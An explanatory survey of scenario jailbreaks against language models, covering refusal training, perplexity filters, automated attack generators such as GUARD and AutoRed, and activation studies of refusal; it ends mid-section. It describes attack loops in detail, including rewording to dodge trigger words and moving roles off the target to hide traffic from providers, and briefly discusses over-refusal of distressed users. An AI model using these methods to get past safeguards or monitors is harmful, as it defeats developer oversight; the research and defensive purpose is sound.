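# How Ordinary Text Is Rewritten into Jailbreak Scenarios, and How Such Prompts Are Detected

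## What a scenario jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A scenario jailbreak places the request inside fiction or role-play, with characters, a setting and a reason why someone in the story needs the information. Every sentence of such a prompt can be correct, ordinary prose. People have written these prompts by hand and shared them online since the first popular chatbots appeared. Researchers have since built programs in which one language model writes the scenarios and another, the target model, receives them. Developers use such programs to find faults in their own models before anyone else does.

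### How a model learns to refuse

A language model that has only learned to continue text does not reliably refuse requests. Developers train it to refuse afterwards, usually in two stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Every safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written policy that separates safe outputs from unsafe ones. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers give a reasoning model the prompt and the policy, and collect its reasoning and answer. A grading model that is also given the policy filters out unsafe answers. The model in training then receives the prompt without the policy and learns to reproduce the reasoning and answer. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the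 model generates its own responses and receives a reward based on whether it refused correctly.

The result is a boundary between prompts the model answers and prompts it refuses, and the model can err on either side. Over-refusal means turning down legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines this error with users who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Their messages mention self-harm but typically express distress and don't ask for harmful help, so a flat refusal turns away someone who needs a conversation. The opposite error is answering a harmful request that doesn't look harmful. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, trace this weakness to training that rewards a model for being both helpful and harmless, two aims that sometimes conflict.

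Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two prompts that asked for the same technical figures on a pyrotechnic subject, neither of which contained a story. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering calculation but refused the one that was slightly more explicit about what the figures were for. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5 with a reward based on the output instead of the prompt. Under this "safe-completion" training, a response gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, each between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *h* × *s*. A clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward even if it is helpful, while a partial answer that stays general, or a refusal that points to a safe alternative, can still receive a substantial reward. In a controlled comparison on prompts from ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues found that this training made models safer on requests with both legitimate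 and harmful uses, and left safety about the same on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones. An OpenAI model did the grading, so the size of the gain depends on how well that grader applies the policies.

### Goal and framing

The o3 example depends on the difference between a prompt's goal, which is what it asks the model to produce, and its framing, which is how it presents that goal.

A request can be reframed as a fictional scene without changing its goal. For example, someone with the harmless question of why bread rises can ask it directly, or can ask for a scene in a village bakery where an apprentice finds that the dough has doubled overnight and the old baker explains why, correctly and in detail. The second prompt adds characters, a setting and a mood, and its answer will be longer and perhaps charming. But a good answer to either prompt has to say that yeast feeds on sugars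 in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps.

The bakery story is not a jailbreak, because models are not trained to refuse questions about bread. A story like it has the form of a jailbreak when its goal is something the model would decline if asked outright. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) calls these prompts goal-preserving framing attacks. The paper borrows the idea of framing from the study of human judgement. In the classic example, one doctor describes a medical treatment as having 90% survival and another describes it as having 10% mortality. People respond differently to the two figures, although both carry the same information. The paper also builds a formal model of the effect in language models, in which the same costs and benefits receive different weights under different framings.

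The distinction also determines what counts as success. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of external safety checks, defines a jailbreak in two steps. Somebody crafts a prompt, and then a judge (a person, a rule or another model) compares the response with the harmful objective. Because the comparison is with the objective rather than the story, a jailbreak has not succeeded if the model writes the scene but leaves out the forbidden content.

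### Odd strings and the perplexity filter

Scenario prompts are written in fluent prose, unlike the prompts produced by an older kind of automated attack. The best-known method of that kind, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), dates from 2023. It takes a plainly harmful request and appends a string of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. A program changes the string step by step, guided by the internals of an open model, and keeps the changes that make a compliant answer more likely. The result is a string of stray punctuation and broken words that no person would write. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested strings of 20 tokens that had gone through 500 such steps.

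Text like that is easy to spot with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. The model reads the text from left to right, and at each token it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of *t* tokens the formula is:

PPL = exp( −(1/*t*) × Σ log p(token *i* | all earlier tokens) )

If the model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20, and less probable tokens would raise it. Ordinary English has low perplexity because most words are fairly predictable from the words before them. A perplexity filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. A windowed version applies the threshold to short stretches of the prompt, so it can catch a short burst of nonsense inside a long normal passage.

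The perplexity filter worked very well against GCG strings. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in a standard collection of harmful ones, and at most 1% of the prompts with GCG strings got through on the five models they tried. This threshold guaranteed that every plain request in the collection would also pass, because the filter measures only how unusual text is, regardless of whether it is harmful. The filter also wrongly flagged roughly one in ten ordinary instructions.

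Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, had the same difficulty. Nearly 90% of their GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under the small model GPT-2, but so did some innocent prompts, especially those with code, mathematics or languages other than English. They got better results by training a classifier, which labels text as allowed or not, on both perplexity and length. Length helped because the innocent prompts with very high perplexity tended to be short, whereas an attack string makes a prompt long. On the test set, the classifier caught 355 machine-made attacks and missed 4, but it missed all 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

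A scenario jailbreak resembles those 23. *GUARD*, a testing system described in the next section, generates prompts with an average perplexity of 35.65 (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Scores from different scoring models are only roughly comparable, but no plausible adjustment would bring 35 close to 1,000.

The most direct recent test comes from Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They define a "semantic" jailbreak as a prompt that reads as fluent language with ordinary perplexity and contains no short stretch of text whose removal would stop it from working. They ran a perplexity detector on 100 such prompts at five thresholds across six open models, and it flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records. The attacks scored below the average benign prompt, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have blocked most normal traffic.

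Those 3,000 records come from only 100 distinct prompts, so the zero is weaker evidence than the record count suggests, though it agrees with the 2023 result. A jailbreak must also get the model to comply after it passes the filter. With no defence in place, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts, while Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56.

The border between the two families has also blurred because machine-made suffixes have become more readable. In 2023 Jain and colleagues tried to make GCG produce more natural strings and found that the attack became much less effective, but later methods produce text that is both natural and effective. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) compares 1,012 machine-made suffixes from five methods, several of which aim for readable text,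 with benign prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the fluent attacks. By design, overall perplexity separated the two groups no better than chance. The paper's own detector tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token and flags a prompt when that uncertainty stays high for a while, compared with a baseline from the developer's fixed instructions. On the 2023 model LLaMA-2-7B, almost 80% of its alarms fell inside the suffix. But the method looks for the point where a normal request ends and a machine-made suffix begins, and there is little reason to expect it to help with a story that has the request woven through it, since such a story has no such point.

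### Why developers automate the search

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system in its owner's interest, to find its faults before others do. People are good at it because they are inventive and try things that real users would try, but they are slow. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) presents automated methods as a complement that can cover far more prompts.

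Writing a good list of test prompts once and running every new model against it would take less work, and two models can only be compared fairly on the same questions. But such lists become less useful over time. Once a list is public, its prompts can end up in the training data of later models, or developers can tune a model to the list. A good score is then weak evidence of how the model handles other prompts. *AutoRISE* (2026) cites both this contamination and saturation, the point at which a test no longer distinguishes between models.

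Well-known jailbreaks also stop working over time, because developers patch them. Luo and Han tested three famous persona templates, which are fixed texts that assign the model a character without rules, on 100 harmful goals. They counted a template as successful on a goal if any of five tries worked. The templates succeeded on 95% to 100% of the goals on Vicuna, an open model from 2023, but on only 0% or 1% on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2024 and 2025. Plain requests with no template succeeded on 7% and 5% of the goals on those two newer models, so adding a template made them more likely to refuse. Luo and Han suspect that safety training had targeted the fixed personas.

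Role-play still worked against GPT-4o in the same experiments when a language model rewrote each request afresh. This method succeeded on 87% of the goals. It had 80 tries per goal, far more than the templates had, but the plain request reached only 11% with the same number of tries. Testing GPT-4o with the old templates alone would therefore have greatly understated its vulnerability. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rewriting barely helped, succeeding on 12% of the goals against 9% for the plain request.

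Researchers are therefore interested in programs that keep producing new prompts. *GPT-Red* (2026) aims to train an attacking model that can work against any target, both to measure robustness and to supply attacks for adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks so that it can resist them later. A generator can produce thousands of variants of one known trick, so the number of prompts alone is a poor measure of what it has found. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how much each finding differs from known attacks and public test sets, whether it works a second time, and how many of the reported failures an expert rejects.

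### Where a defender can look

Training is a model's first defence, and developers add checks around the model. An attack on a guarded system must both make the target model produce harmful content and get past the checks. Wang and colleagues sort these checks into three groups by when they act.

The earliest place to check for a jailbreak is the prompt, where an attack can be stopped before the target model processes it. Perplexity filters and classifiers trained on harmful text are both used here, but a classifier can miss a new disguise that resembles nothing in its training data. Some newer checks try to recover the goal from the framing by using a language model to state what the user wants, and then judge that statement.

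There is evidence that refusal leaves a readable trace in the target model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads and writes. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared cases where a model declines because it lacks the knowledge with cases where it declines for safety, and found a shared internal commitment to refuse that then takes a different form for each reason. The paper covers only single exchanges with open models. The practical obstacle is that a company renting a model over the internet usually cannot read its activations, while the model's developer can.

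The last place to check is the response. In the bakery story, the answer has to mention the yeast and the carbon dioxide, whichever character does the explaining, or the prompt has failed. A check on the response can therefore look for the content itself and rely less on judging the motive behind the prompt. But it can't run until the target model has written something, and a user watching the screen will notice the delay.

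## How a generator builds a scenario from text fragments

GUARD, the system with the low perplexity figure quoted earlier, writes scenario jailbreaks automatically. Jin and colleagues published a first version in February 2024 and an expanded one in August 2025. They built GUARD to check whether a model follows official guidelines, such as the EU's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. These guidelines are broad, so a tester first needs specific questions that a model should refuse.

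In the 2024 version, a language model acting as translator turns a guideline into questions of this kind. The 2025 version divides that job among four roles, which analyse the guideline, propose situations where someone might break it, write a question, and review that question. GUARD then asks the target model the question with no story around it. If the target answers, GUARD reports a violation without trying a jailbreak. Only the questions the target refuses go on to the scenario stage.

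### Where the fragments come from

GUARD starts each scenario with a handful of fragments taken from existing jailbreak prompts rather than from arbitrary prose, though many of them look harmless on their own. Jin and colleagues downloaded 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks, and cut them into sentences and phrases. They sorted these fragments by their role in the original prompts and stored them in a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. To begin a new scenario, the program randomly draws fragments of different kinds, with common wordings more likely to be drawn than rare ones.

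GUARD therefore recycles material that people had already used to jailbreak models. When Jin and colleagues tried the 78 prompts on four models from 2023, 29 to 47 of them no longer worked, depending on the model. They then gave GUARD the failed prompts as starting scenarios, and its revisions made 59% to 71% of them work again. This fits Luo and Han's finding that new role-play worked on GPT-4o but well-known templates did not.

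When a scenario succeeds, GUARD also splits it into fragments and adds them to the graph. A defender can search incoming prompts for phrases from the published jailbreaks, but this search is likely to find less as new material enters the graph.

### Joining the fragments

The generator is a language model that receives the fragments and writes a passage connecting them. Three everyday sentences are enough to show the step:

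- The station café was almost empty.
- Marta had missed her train.
- The man at the next table was a retired teacher.

In this order they read like notes. A generator might turn them into the following passage:

> Marta had missed her train, so she sat down in the station café. It was empty apart from a retired teacher eating a roll at the next table. She looked at the roll and asked him a question.

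The program then adds the question exactly as it stood: "Why does bread rise?"

The generator has put the events in order, supplied a cause and invented a roll that leads up to the question, but it has left the question unchanged. Jin and colleagues write the finished prompt as P = S ⊕ Q, where S is the scenario, Q is the question and ⊕ means placing one text directly after the other. In the bakery scene the request was part of the story, whereas a GUARD prompt follows the scenario with the same plain question that the target has already refused.

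### Revising the scenario

The first attempt often fails, so GUARD revises the scenario in a loop. The evaluator scores how similar the target's response is to a typical refusal. A low score counts as a success. If the score is high, the optimizer suggests changes and the generator rewrites the scenario. The loop runs for at most ten rounds, and the wording of the question stays the same throughout.

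| Role | What enters | What leaves | What the provider of the model in this role could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator (2024 version) | A guideline | A test question and a typical refusal | A request to write questions that break a guideline |
| Generator | Fragments at first, later the current scenario and advice | A scenario | What looks like an ordinary editing task |
| Target model | The scenario followed by the question | A response | The full prompt and response, once per round |
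| Evaluator | The response and the typical refusal | A similarity score | A request to compare two texts, one of them a refusal |
| Optimizer | The scenario, the question, the response and the score | Advice in plain language | A request for help in getting past a refusal |

A single defender's view of this process depends on where the roles run. If someone runs the generator, evaluator and optimizer on a private computer, the target's provider sees only the prompts sent to the target and its replies. In GUARD's default setup, the target model also plays all the other roles. In the GPT-4 experiments, GPT-4 therefore also received the requests to write, score and revise scenarios, and OpenAI could in principle have observed the whole loop. The optimizer's requests would have been the most revealing, because they contain both the forbidden question and a request for a way around the refusal.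 Moving the roles to a different model hides this traffic, but Jin and colleagues found that it also lowered the success rate.

The target's own traffic can still reveal the loop, since it contains a run of prompts with the same question in different stories. There is some evidence that defenders can use such patterns. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and passes suspicious groups to a language model for review. They designed it for cyberattacks split across many accounts, but in two months of red teaming it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same attack when they moved to a new session or account.

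Those testers disguised their requests as code review or debugging, so the result may not fully apply to requests disguised as fiction. Brown and colleagues also warn that an attacker who works hard to disguise each request, or has a strong jailbreak, can still hide the evidence. GUARD's fixed question should make its prompts easier to group, although a long story around a short question could make two prompts look less alike than they are.

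### How GuardVal changes the feedback

*GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, July 2025) shares some of GUARD's designers and uses a similar loop. One attacking model fills the roles of translator, generator, evaluator and optimizer, and another model defends. The translator turns guidelines into prompts, as in the first version of GUARD, and the generator writes scenarios around them. When an attempt fails, the evaluator describes the problem in words instead of only giving a score, and the generator uses that feedback to draft a new scenario.

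GuardVal differs from GUARD most in its optimizer. GUARD's optimizer gives advice on the current scenario. GuardVal's tracks the attempts over several rounds and changes the feedback when they start to repeat, because a search that reacts only to its last failure can cycle through nearly identical stories. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which Google's Gemini played both attacker and defender. Gemini failed to jailbreak itself within ten rounds without the optimizer, and succeeded once they put it back. This single example shows that attempts can get stuck this way, but not how often they do.

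These loops can also break down when the attacking model refuses its role. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, sometimes refused to write feedback as the evaluator, and the attempt had to start again with a new prompt. Safety training can therefore interrupt an attack even when the trained model isn't the target.

### Changing the request itself

GUARD adds context around an existing request without changing the request itself. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods like this from those that rewrite the request.

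In the bread example, "What makes dough swell overnight?" rewords the request but keeps its goal. "How do I get a lighter loaf?" sounds similar, but a good answer could be entirely about kneading and oven temperature. A program that keeps rewriting a request can drift from rewording it to changing its goal. If the request is forbidden, the target may then answer something milder than the original question, and the test may still record a success.

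A fixed question rules out that drift. It also allows a direct comparison, since the target refused the question alone and then answered the same words after a scenario. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt on different tries. A tester can estimate how often this happens by repeating the plain question, which is much harder when the question keeps changing.

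*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) rewrites existing harmful prompts using personas, which are short profiles of imagined people. Some are red-teaming experts, and others are ordinary users such as a yoga instructor. A language model infers from the profile what tone, motive and pretext the person might bring to the request. This method produced more successful attacks than RainbowPlus, an earlier program that varies prompts by risk category and attack style, and its prompts were about as varied. The size of the gain depended on the persona and how the program assigned it.

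AutoRed, from October 2025, starts from descriptions of people in public collections, without an initial request. The main collection it cites is Persona Hub, which Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They gave a language model pieces of text from the web and asked who would be likely to read or write each one. A clinical guideline on injections for children, for instance, led to a paediatric nurse. To reach people who leave few traces online, they then asked who might be close to each person, and the nurse led to a child with a chronic illness. After removing near-duplicates, they had just over a billion descriptions, most one or two sentences long.

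Ge and colleagues made the collection to generate varied training data, such as mathematics problems that suit a chemist or a removal driver. AutoRed's raw material is therefore ordinary, unlike GUARD's. The generator introduces the harm in the next step, when it writes a harmful request from that person's point of view. The finished prompt contains no original question that a defender could look for.

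AutoRed also gives model providers less evidence of how its prompts were developed. Diao and colleagues first collected responses from six small open models and used them to train a verifier, which scores each request from 0 to 6 by predicting how many of the six would give a harmful answer. High-scoring requests go into the test set, and the generator rewrites low-scoring ones. Once the verifier is trained, AutoRed can score and rewrite requests without contacting the model under test. The providers of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the models in the evaluation, would have received the finished prompts but none of the failed drafts.

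### What rewriting contributes

Jin and colleagues measured how much each role contributes by disabling one at a time, a method called ablation. With GPT-4 as the target, the full system succeeded on 77.2% of 500 questions. Without the generator, success fell by 37.0 percentage points to about 40%, and without the optimizer it fell by 42.8 points to about 34%.

The figures depend on how Jin and colleagues disabled each role. They disabled the generator by joining the fragments end to end without editing them, and the optimizer by replacing its advice with random swaps of 10% of the words for synonyms in every round. Because the generator also carries out the optimizer's advice, removing it removes the guided revision too, so the two losses overlap and can't be added together.

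Scenarios that the generator wrote and that then went through random word swaps did slightly worse on GPT-4 than unedited fragments, most likely because the swaps damaged the text. If so, the 42.8-point loss overstates how much the advice helped, because part of it came from the swaps that replaced the advice.

In the first GUARD paper, unedited fragments of earlier jailbreaks worked on 43% to 55% of questions across the four models from 2023, compared with 79% to 86% for the full system. Rewriting the fragments into a story therefore improved an attack that already worked about half the time against those models.

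The generator helped partly by making the scenario coherent. When Jin and colleagues drew fragments from one unsorted list, so that several could do the same job, success fell sharply. They attributed this to prompts that were long, repetitive and hard to understand, with more than one persona in the same text. A scenario can affect a target model's answer only if the model can follow it, and a generator can remove contradictions that a random draw leaves in.

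Rewriting can also remove words that trigger a refusal. In a GuardVal case study, the early prompts contained explicit terms such as "rumor" and "damage", while the later, successful ones used subtler language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many models were reacting to alarming words without understanding the guidelines more deeply. The case study describes whole prompts, so the milder words may have been in the story, the request or both. GUARD changes only the story, so any alarming word in the question remains in the final prompt.

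AutoRed is free to change the request itself, and it can word requests so mildly that models often don't recognise them as risky. Diao and colleagues gave its requests to several models from 2024 and asked only whether each one might lead to an unsafe answer. On the set with the highest verifier scores, Llama 3 70B recognised 16% as risky and GPT-4o 70%. Both recognised nearly all the requests in older, human-written test sets. Many AutoRed requests read like technical questions from a professional, and some may be close to questions that real professionals ask, so a low recognition rate can reflect ambiguous requests as well as missed harm.

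Most rewrites fail. Diao and colleagues took 50,000 requests with a verifier score of zero and had Mistral Large, AutoRed's generator, rewrite them. After one round, 618 of them, or about 1.2%, scored 5 or 6. Those rewrites did far better against GPT-4o than the originals had, but that comparison leaves out the many that failed the filter. The generator therefore relies heavily on a filter to pick out its few good drafts.

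The starting material limits how varied the results can be. To measure variety, Diao and colleagues converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the average distance between prompts in a set. The average was 0.80 and 0.83 for AutoRed's two sets, 0.67 and 0.65 for ReNeLLM and GPTFuzzer, which start from existing requests, and 0.47 for GCG, which produces strings of broken words. Some of this gap comes from the measure, because prompts that share a long template score as similar even when the requests inside them differ. That similarity helps defenders, because a filter that has learned a shared template can recognise it around a new request. AutoRed's prompts contain much less repeated text for a filter to learn.

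## Why a story around a request can change the answer

A GUARD prompt ends with the exact question that the target model has already refused, yet the model often answers it. There are two main explanations. The model may still detect that the request is harmful but, because of the story, give the harm less weight when deciding whether to refuse. Or the story may keep the model from detecting the harm at all. In the first case, a defender with access to the model's internals can look for signs that it detected the harm. Otherwise, the defender needs another way to identify the prompt.

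### Weights and a threshold

Farzam and colleagues put the first explanation into a formula. They treat the language model as an agent that chooses between complying and refusing. The goal of the prompt determines a list of rewards, *r*, and a list of penalties, *b*, with one entry for each consideration that bears on the choice. The framing *F* determines how much weight each consideration gets, written ω(F). The model complies if the weighted total exceeds a threshold *U*, which it acquired in safety training:

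ω(F)ᵀ(r − b) > U

The raised T means that each weight multiplies the matching entry of r − b, and the products are then added up.

Suppose a model weighs two considerations, usefulness and harm, with net payoffs of +3 and −4, and complies if the weighted total is above a threshold of 0. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the total is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, so the model refuses. A story that draws attention to usefulness might change the weights to 0.7 and 0.3. The total is then 2.1 − 1.2 = +0.9, so the model complies, although the payoffs haven't changed.

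If the two weights add up to 1, the answer changes from refusal to compliance once the weight on usefulness passes 4/7, or about 0.57. A more harmful request needs a bigger shift. If the payoff for harm is −30, that weight would have to pass 0.91. Small shifts can also add up. Moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.55 leaves the total at −0.15, which is still a refusal, but a second shift of the same size raises the total to +0.2.

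The formula comes from research on human attitudes. That research covers pairs of equivalent statements, like the survival and mortality figures, and also messages that keep the same content but stress some considerations over others. One explanation is that people form an attitude by adding up weighted considerations, and the message changes the weights.

When applied to language models, this is an analogy, not a measured mechanism. The payoffs above are invented, and Farzam and colleagues did not measure weights, payoffs or a threshold in any model. Their experiments test FrameShield, a detector of unusual framing. Unless the weights are measured independently, one can choose them to fit almost any pattern of answers.

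The formula also assumes that the model estimates the harm correctly. If a story made a harm of −4 look like −1, equal weights would give 1.5 − 0.5 = +1.0. The model would then comply for a different reason, and we couldn't tell the two reasons apart from the answer alone.

### How far framing moves refusal

Showing that framing matters is easier than showing why. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 for replies that dodge a claim, for example by attacking the person who made it. The test combined 80 claims, from a football result to the flat Earth, with three such tricks and seven framings. Two other models judged the almost 24,000 responses.

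The claim made little difference to the refusal rate, which ranged from 19% to 30% across claims when averaged over models and prompts. The framing mattered much more for two of the models. GPT-5.5 never refused when the prompt asked for teaching examples, and always refused when it mentioned a political campaign and named the trick to use. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 0.6% and 85% of the time in those two cases. When the campaign prompt didn't name a trick, GPT-5.5 refused 91% of the time and Claude 72%. DeepSeek and Grok almost never refused under any framing. Including them in the average roughly halves the spread across claims, so the spread for GPT-5.5 and Claude alone must be about 22 points, still far smaller than the effect of framing.

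Framing can also make a model stricter. Both Claude and GPT-5.5 refused the plain request about a third of the time, and refused much more often when the prompt openly stated an intention to manipulate people. In the formula, a frame like this can move weight towards harm.

These results don't show that framing outweighs the severity of harm, because every prompt asked for the same fairly mild kind of rhetoric, even though the claims differed in subject and truth. The rhetorical trick is part of the goal, and changing it moved refusal rates by more than 80 points under some framings. Some of that effect may come from the personal attacks, the only prompts that named a target (a fictional one). The framings also changed several things at once, including the model's role, the output format and the stated purpose, so Kanke attributes the effect of framing to the structure of the request as a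 whole.

Some of the change in refusal may be reasonable. Under the teaching frame, between 89% and 99% of each model's responses named the trick they were demonstrating. A labelled example for a class has a different use from an unlabelled one for a campaign, so a model has reason to treat them differently. A jailbreak exploits this sensitivity to purpose by giving the model an invented one.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

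Researchers examine a model's activations to find out whether it still represents the request as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that a chat system adds after it. They included cases where the model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

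When the model answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused. After the formatting tokens, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. In the activations, requests were therefore grouped by harmfulness at the earlier point and by whether the model would answer them at the later one.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether these were two separate signals. They took the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones. This difference is a "direction" that can be added to the activations for another prompt. They calculated a harmfulness direction at the earlier point and a refusal direction at the later one. Adding either direction to the activations for a harmless request could make a model refuse it, so they could not distinguish the two by refusals alone.

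They therefore gave the model a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, and asked whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", meaning that the model now judged the harmless request to be harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The refusal direction may be rather shallow, since "No" is also a word of refusal. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers agreed that the direction may promote such words directly without representing a decision to decline.

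For jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was generally weak, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some. This fits the idea that a jailbreak can prevent a refusal even when the model still represents the request as harmful. Since the harmfulness signal stayed strong for only some prompts, other jailbreaks may work differently.

### What role-play changes inside the model

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison. It pairs each of 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, with a benign counterpart that has the same topic, grammar and output format. If bread were a forbidden subject and cake were not, "Why does bread rise?" and "Why does cake rise?" would form such a pair. Because the paired requests are otherwise so similar, a difference in the model's activations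 should mostly reflect the forbidden part.

The experiment used four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. Each model received the requests alone and inside four fixed scenarios, all of which cast the model as a professional with a task. The models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests when they received them alone, depending on the model and the collection of requests, and between 0% and 10% on average across the scenarios.

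For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts contained a short standard instruction that the scenario prompts lacked, so the scenarios may not account for the whole drop in refusals. Gemma received no such instruction in either condition, and its refusals also fell.

To measure what happened inside, Chowdhury and colleagues subtracted the average activations for the benign requests from the average for the harmful ones. They did this without a scenario, which gives a reference difference *r*, and again with the scenario, which gives a difference *d*. The score compares the two:

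score = (d · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and a score near 0 means almost nothing remains along it. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. If r = (2, 0) and d = (1.6, 0.5), the score is 3.2/4 = 0.8. If d = (0.2, 0.3), it is 0.4/4 = 0.1.

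They calculated the score in two places and named each result. Harmfulness retention is the score over the tokens of the request itself. Refusal transfer is the score over the formatting tokens that open the model's answer, which are the last tokens the model reads before writing. The table gives both scores for the last quarter of each model's layers. "Lost" covers requests that the model refused when they stood alone but not inside the scenario, and "kept" covers requests it refused both times.

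| Collection | Model | Harmfulness retention, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal lost | Refusal transfer, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench | Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| AdvBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| AdvBench | Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No cases |
| HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| HarmBench | Gemma 2 9B | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
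| HarmBench | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| HarmBench | Qwen3 14B | 0.88 | 0.09 | No cases |

The difference between harmful and benign requests stayed strong at the request but mostly disappeared at the start of the answer. Harmfulness retention was about as high when refusals persisted (0.74 to 0.85) as when they didn't, so it doesn't explain why some persisted. Refusal transfer was consistently higher when refusals persisted.

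Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between the request and the start of the answer the safety relay. The name suggests that a message gets lost on the way, which the data don't quite establish. These models read from left to right, so text after the request can affect the activations at the start of the answer but not those at the request. Every scenario put some text after the request, so part of the contrast between the two columns follows from how the models are built. The gap between lost and kept refusals is better evidence, because both groups went through the same scenarios. Very few refusals survived in some scenarios, but the gap remained after Chowdhury and colleagues excluded the scenarios with the smallest groups.

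The same pattern appeared in the much larger Llama 3.1 70B and in Qwen3 when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning did little to protect Qwen3, which still gave harmful answers to 91% of the AdvBench requests and 88% of the HarmBench requests inside the scenarios.

Prompts modelled on GUARD produced a similar result. Chowdhury and colleagues generated three such prompts for each of 50 requests per model, and at least one of the three worked for 46% to 62% of the requests. For those requests, harmfulness retention was 0.88 to 0.94 and refusal transfer was 0.05 to 0.09, averaged over all layers. GUARD's format puts the story before the question, so the story can affect how the model processes the question. If these prompts kept that order, reading direction can't explain the high retention. The test was small and did not use the full GUARD system.

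### Bringing the refusal back

A weak signal at the start of the answer could be a side effect of compliance rather than a cause. To test this, Chowdhury and colleagues left each scenario prompt unchanged and added the missing part of the harmful-benign difference back into the activations at that point. If the signal doesn't affect the decision, the model should still comply.

Refusals mostly returned in three of the models. At the best setting for each scenario, Llama refused 100% of the requests that had previously succeeded with that scenario. Gemma refused 92% to 100% of them on AdvBench and 76% to 94% on HarmBench, and Qwen2.5 refused 71% to 100% across both. Qwen3's results varied widely between scenarios. On AdvBench, its refusals rose by 99 and 100 percentage points in two scenarios but by only 0.2 in a third. On HarmBench, they rose by 26.5 and 100 points in the two scenarios with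 results.

These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and the correction was tested on the same requests it was derived from. Chowdhury and colleagues call this part exploratory. The figures show that a change at the start of the answer can restore refusal, but they probably overstate how well one fixed correction would work on new requests.

A stricter experiment calculated the corrections on one group of requests and tested them on 258 others. Each correction was meant to undo the effect of one part of the scenario. In some settings, the corrections reduced harmful answers in all four models, by 11 to 72 percentage points on average, but in others, several of the corrections had almost no effect. Most of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier stages of the project, so this was not a completely fresh test either.

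The corrections also affected harmless requests, and one raised their refusal rate by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. A correction that only restored sensitivity to harm should not have changed that rate, so this one seems to have worked at least partly by making the models more likely to refuse in general. The experiments therefore support the claim that a model's state at the start of its answer influences whether it refuses. They give weaker support to the claim that role-play succeeds because information about harm does not reach that point.

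### How the parts of a scenario interact

Chowdhury and colleagues also divided each scenario into three parts: the role given to the model, the situation around the request, and the instructions that follow it. They tested all eight combinations, from the bare request to the full scenario, on 257 AdvBench and 200 HarmBench requests. This time they kept the standard instruction the same throughout, so it could not influence the comparison.

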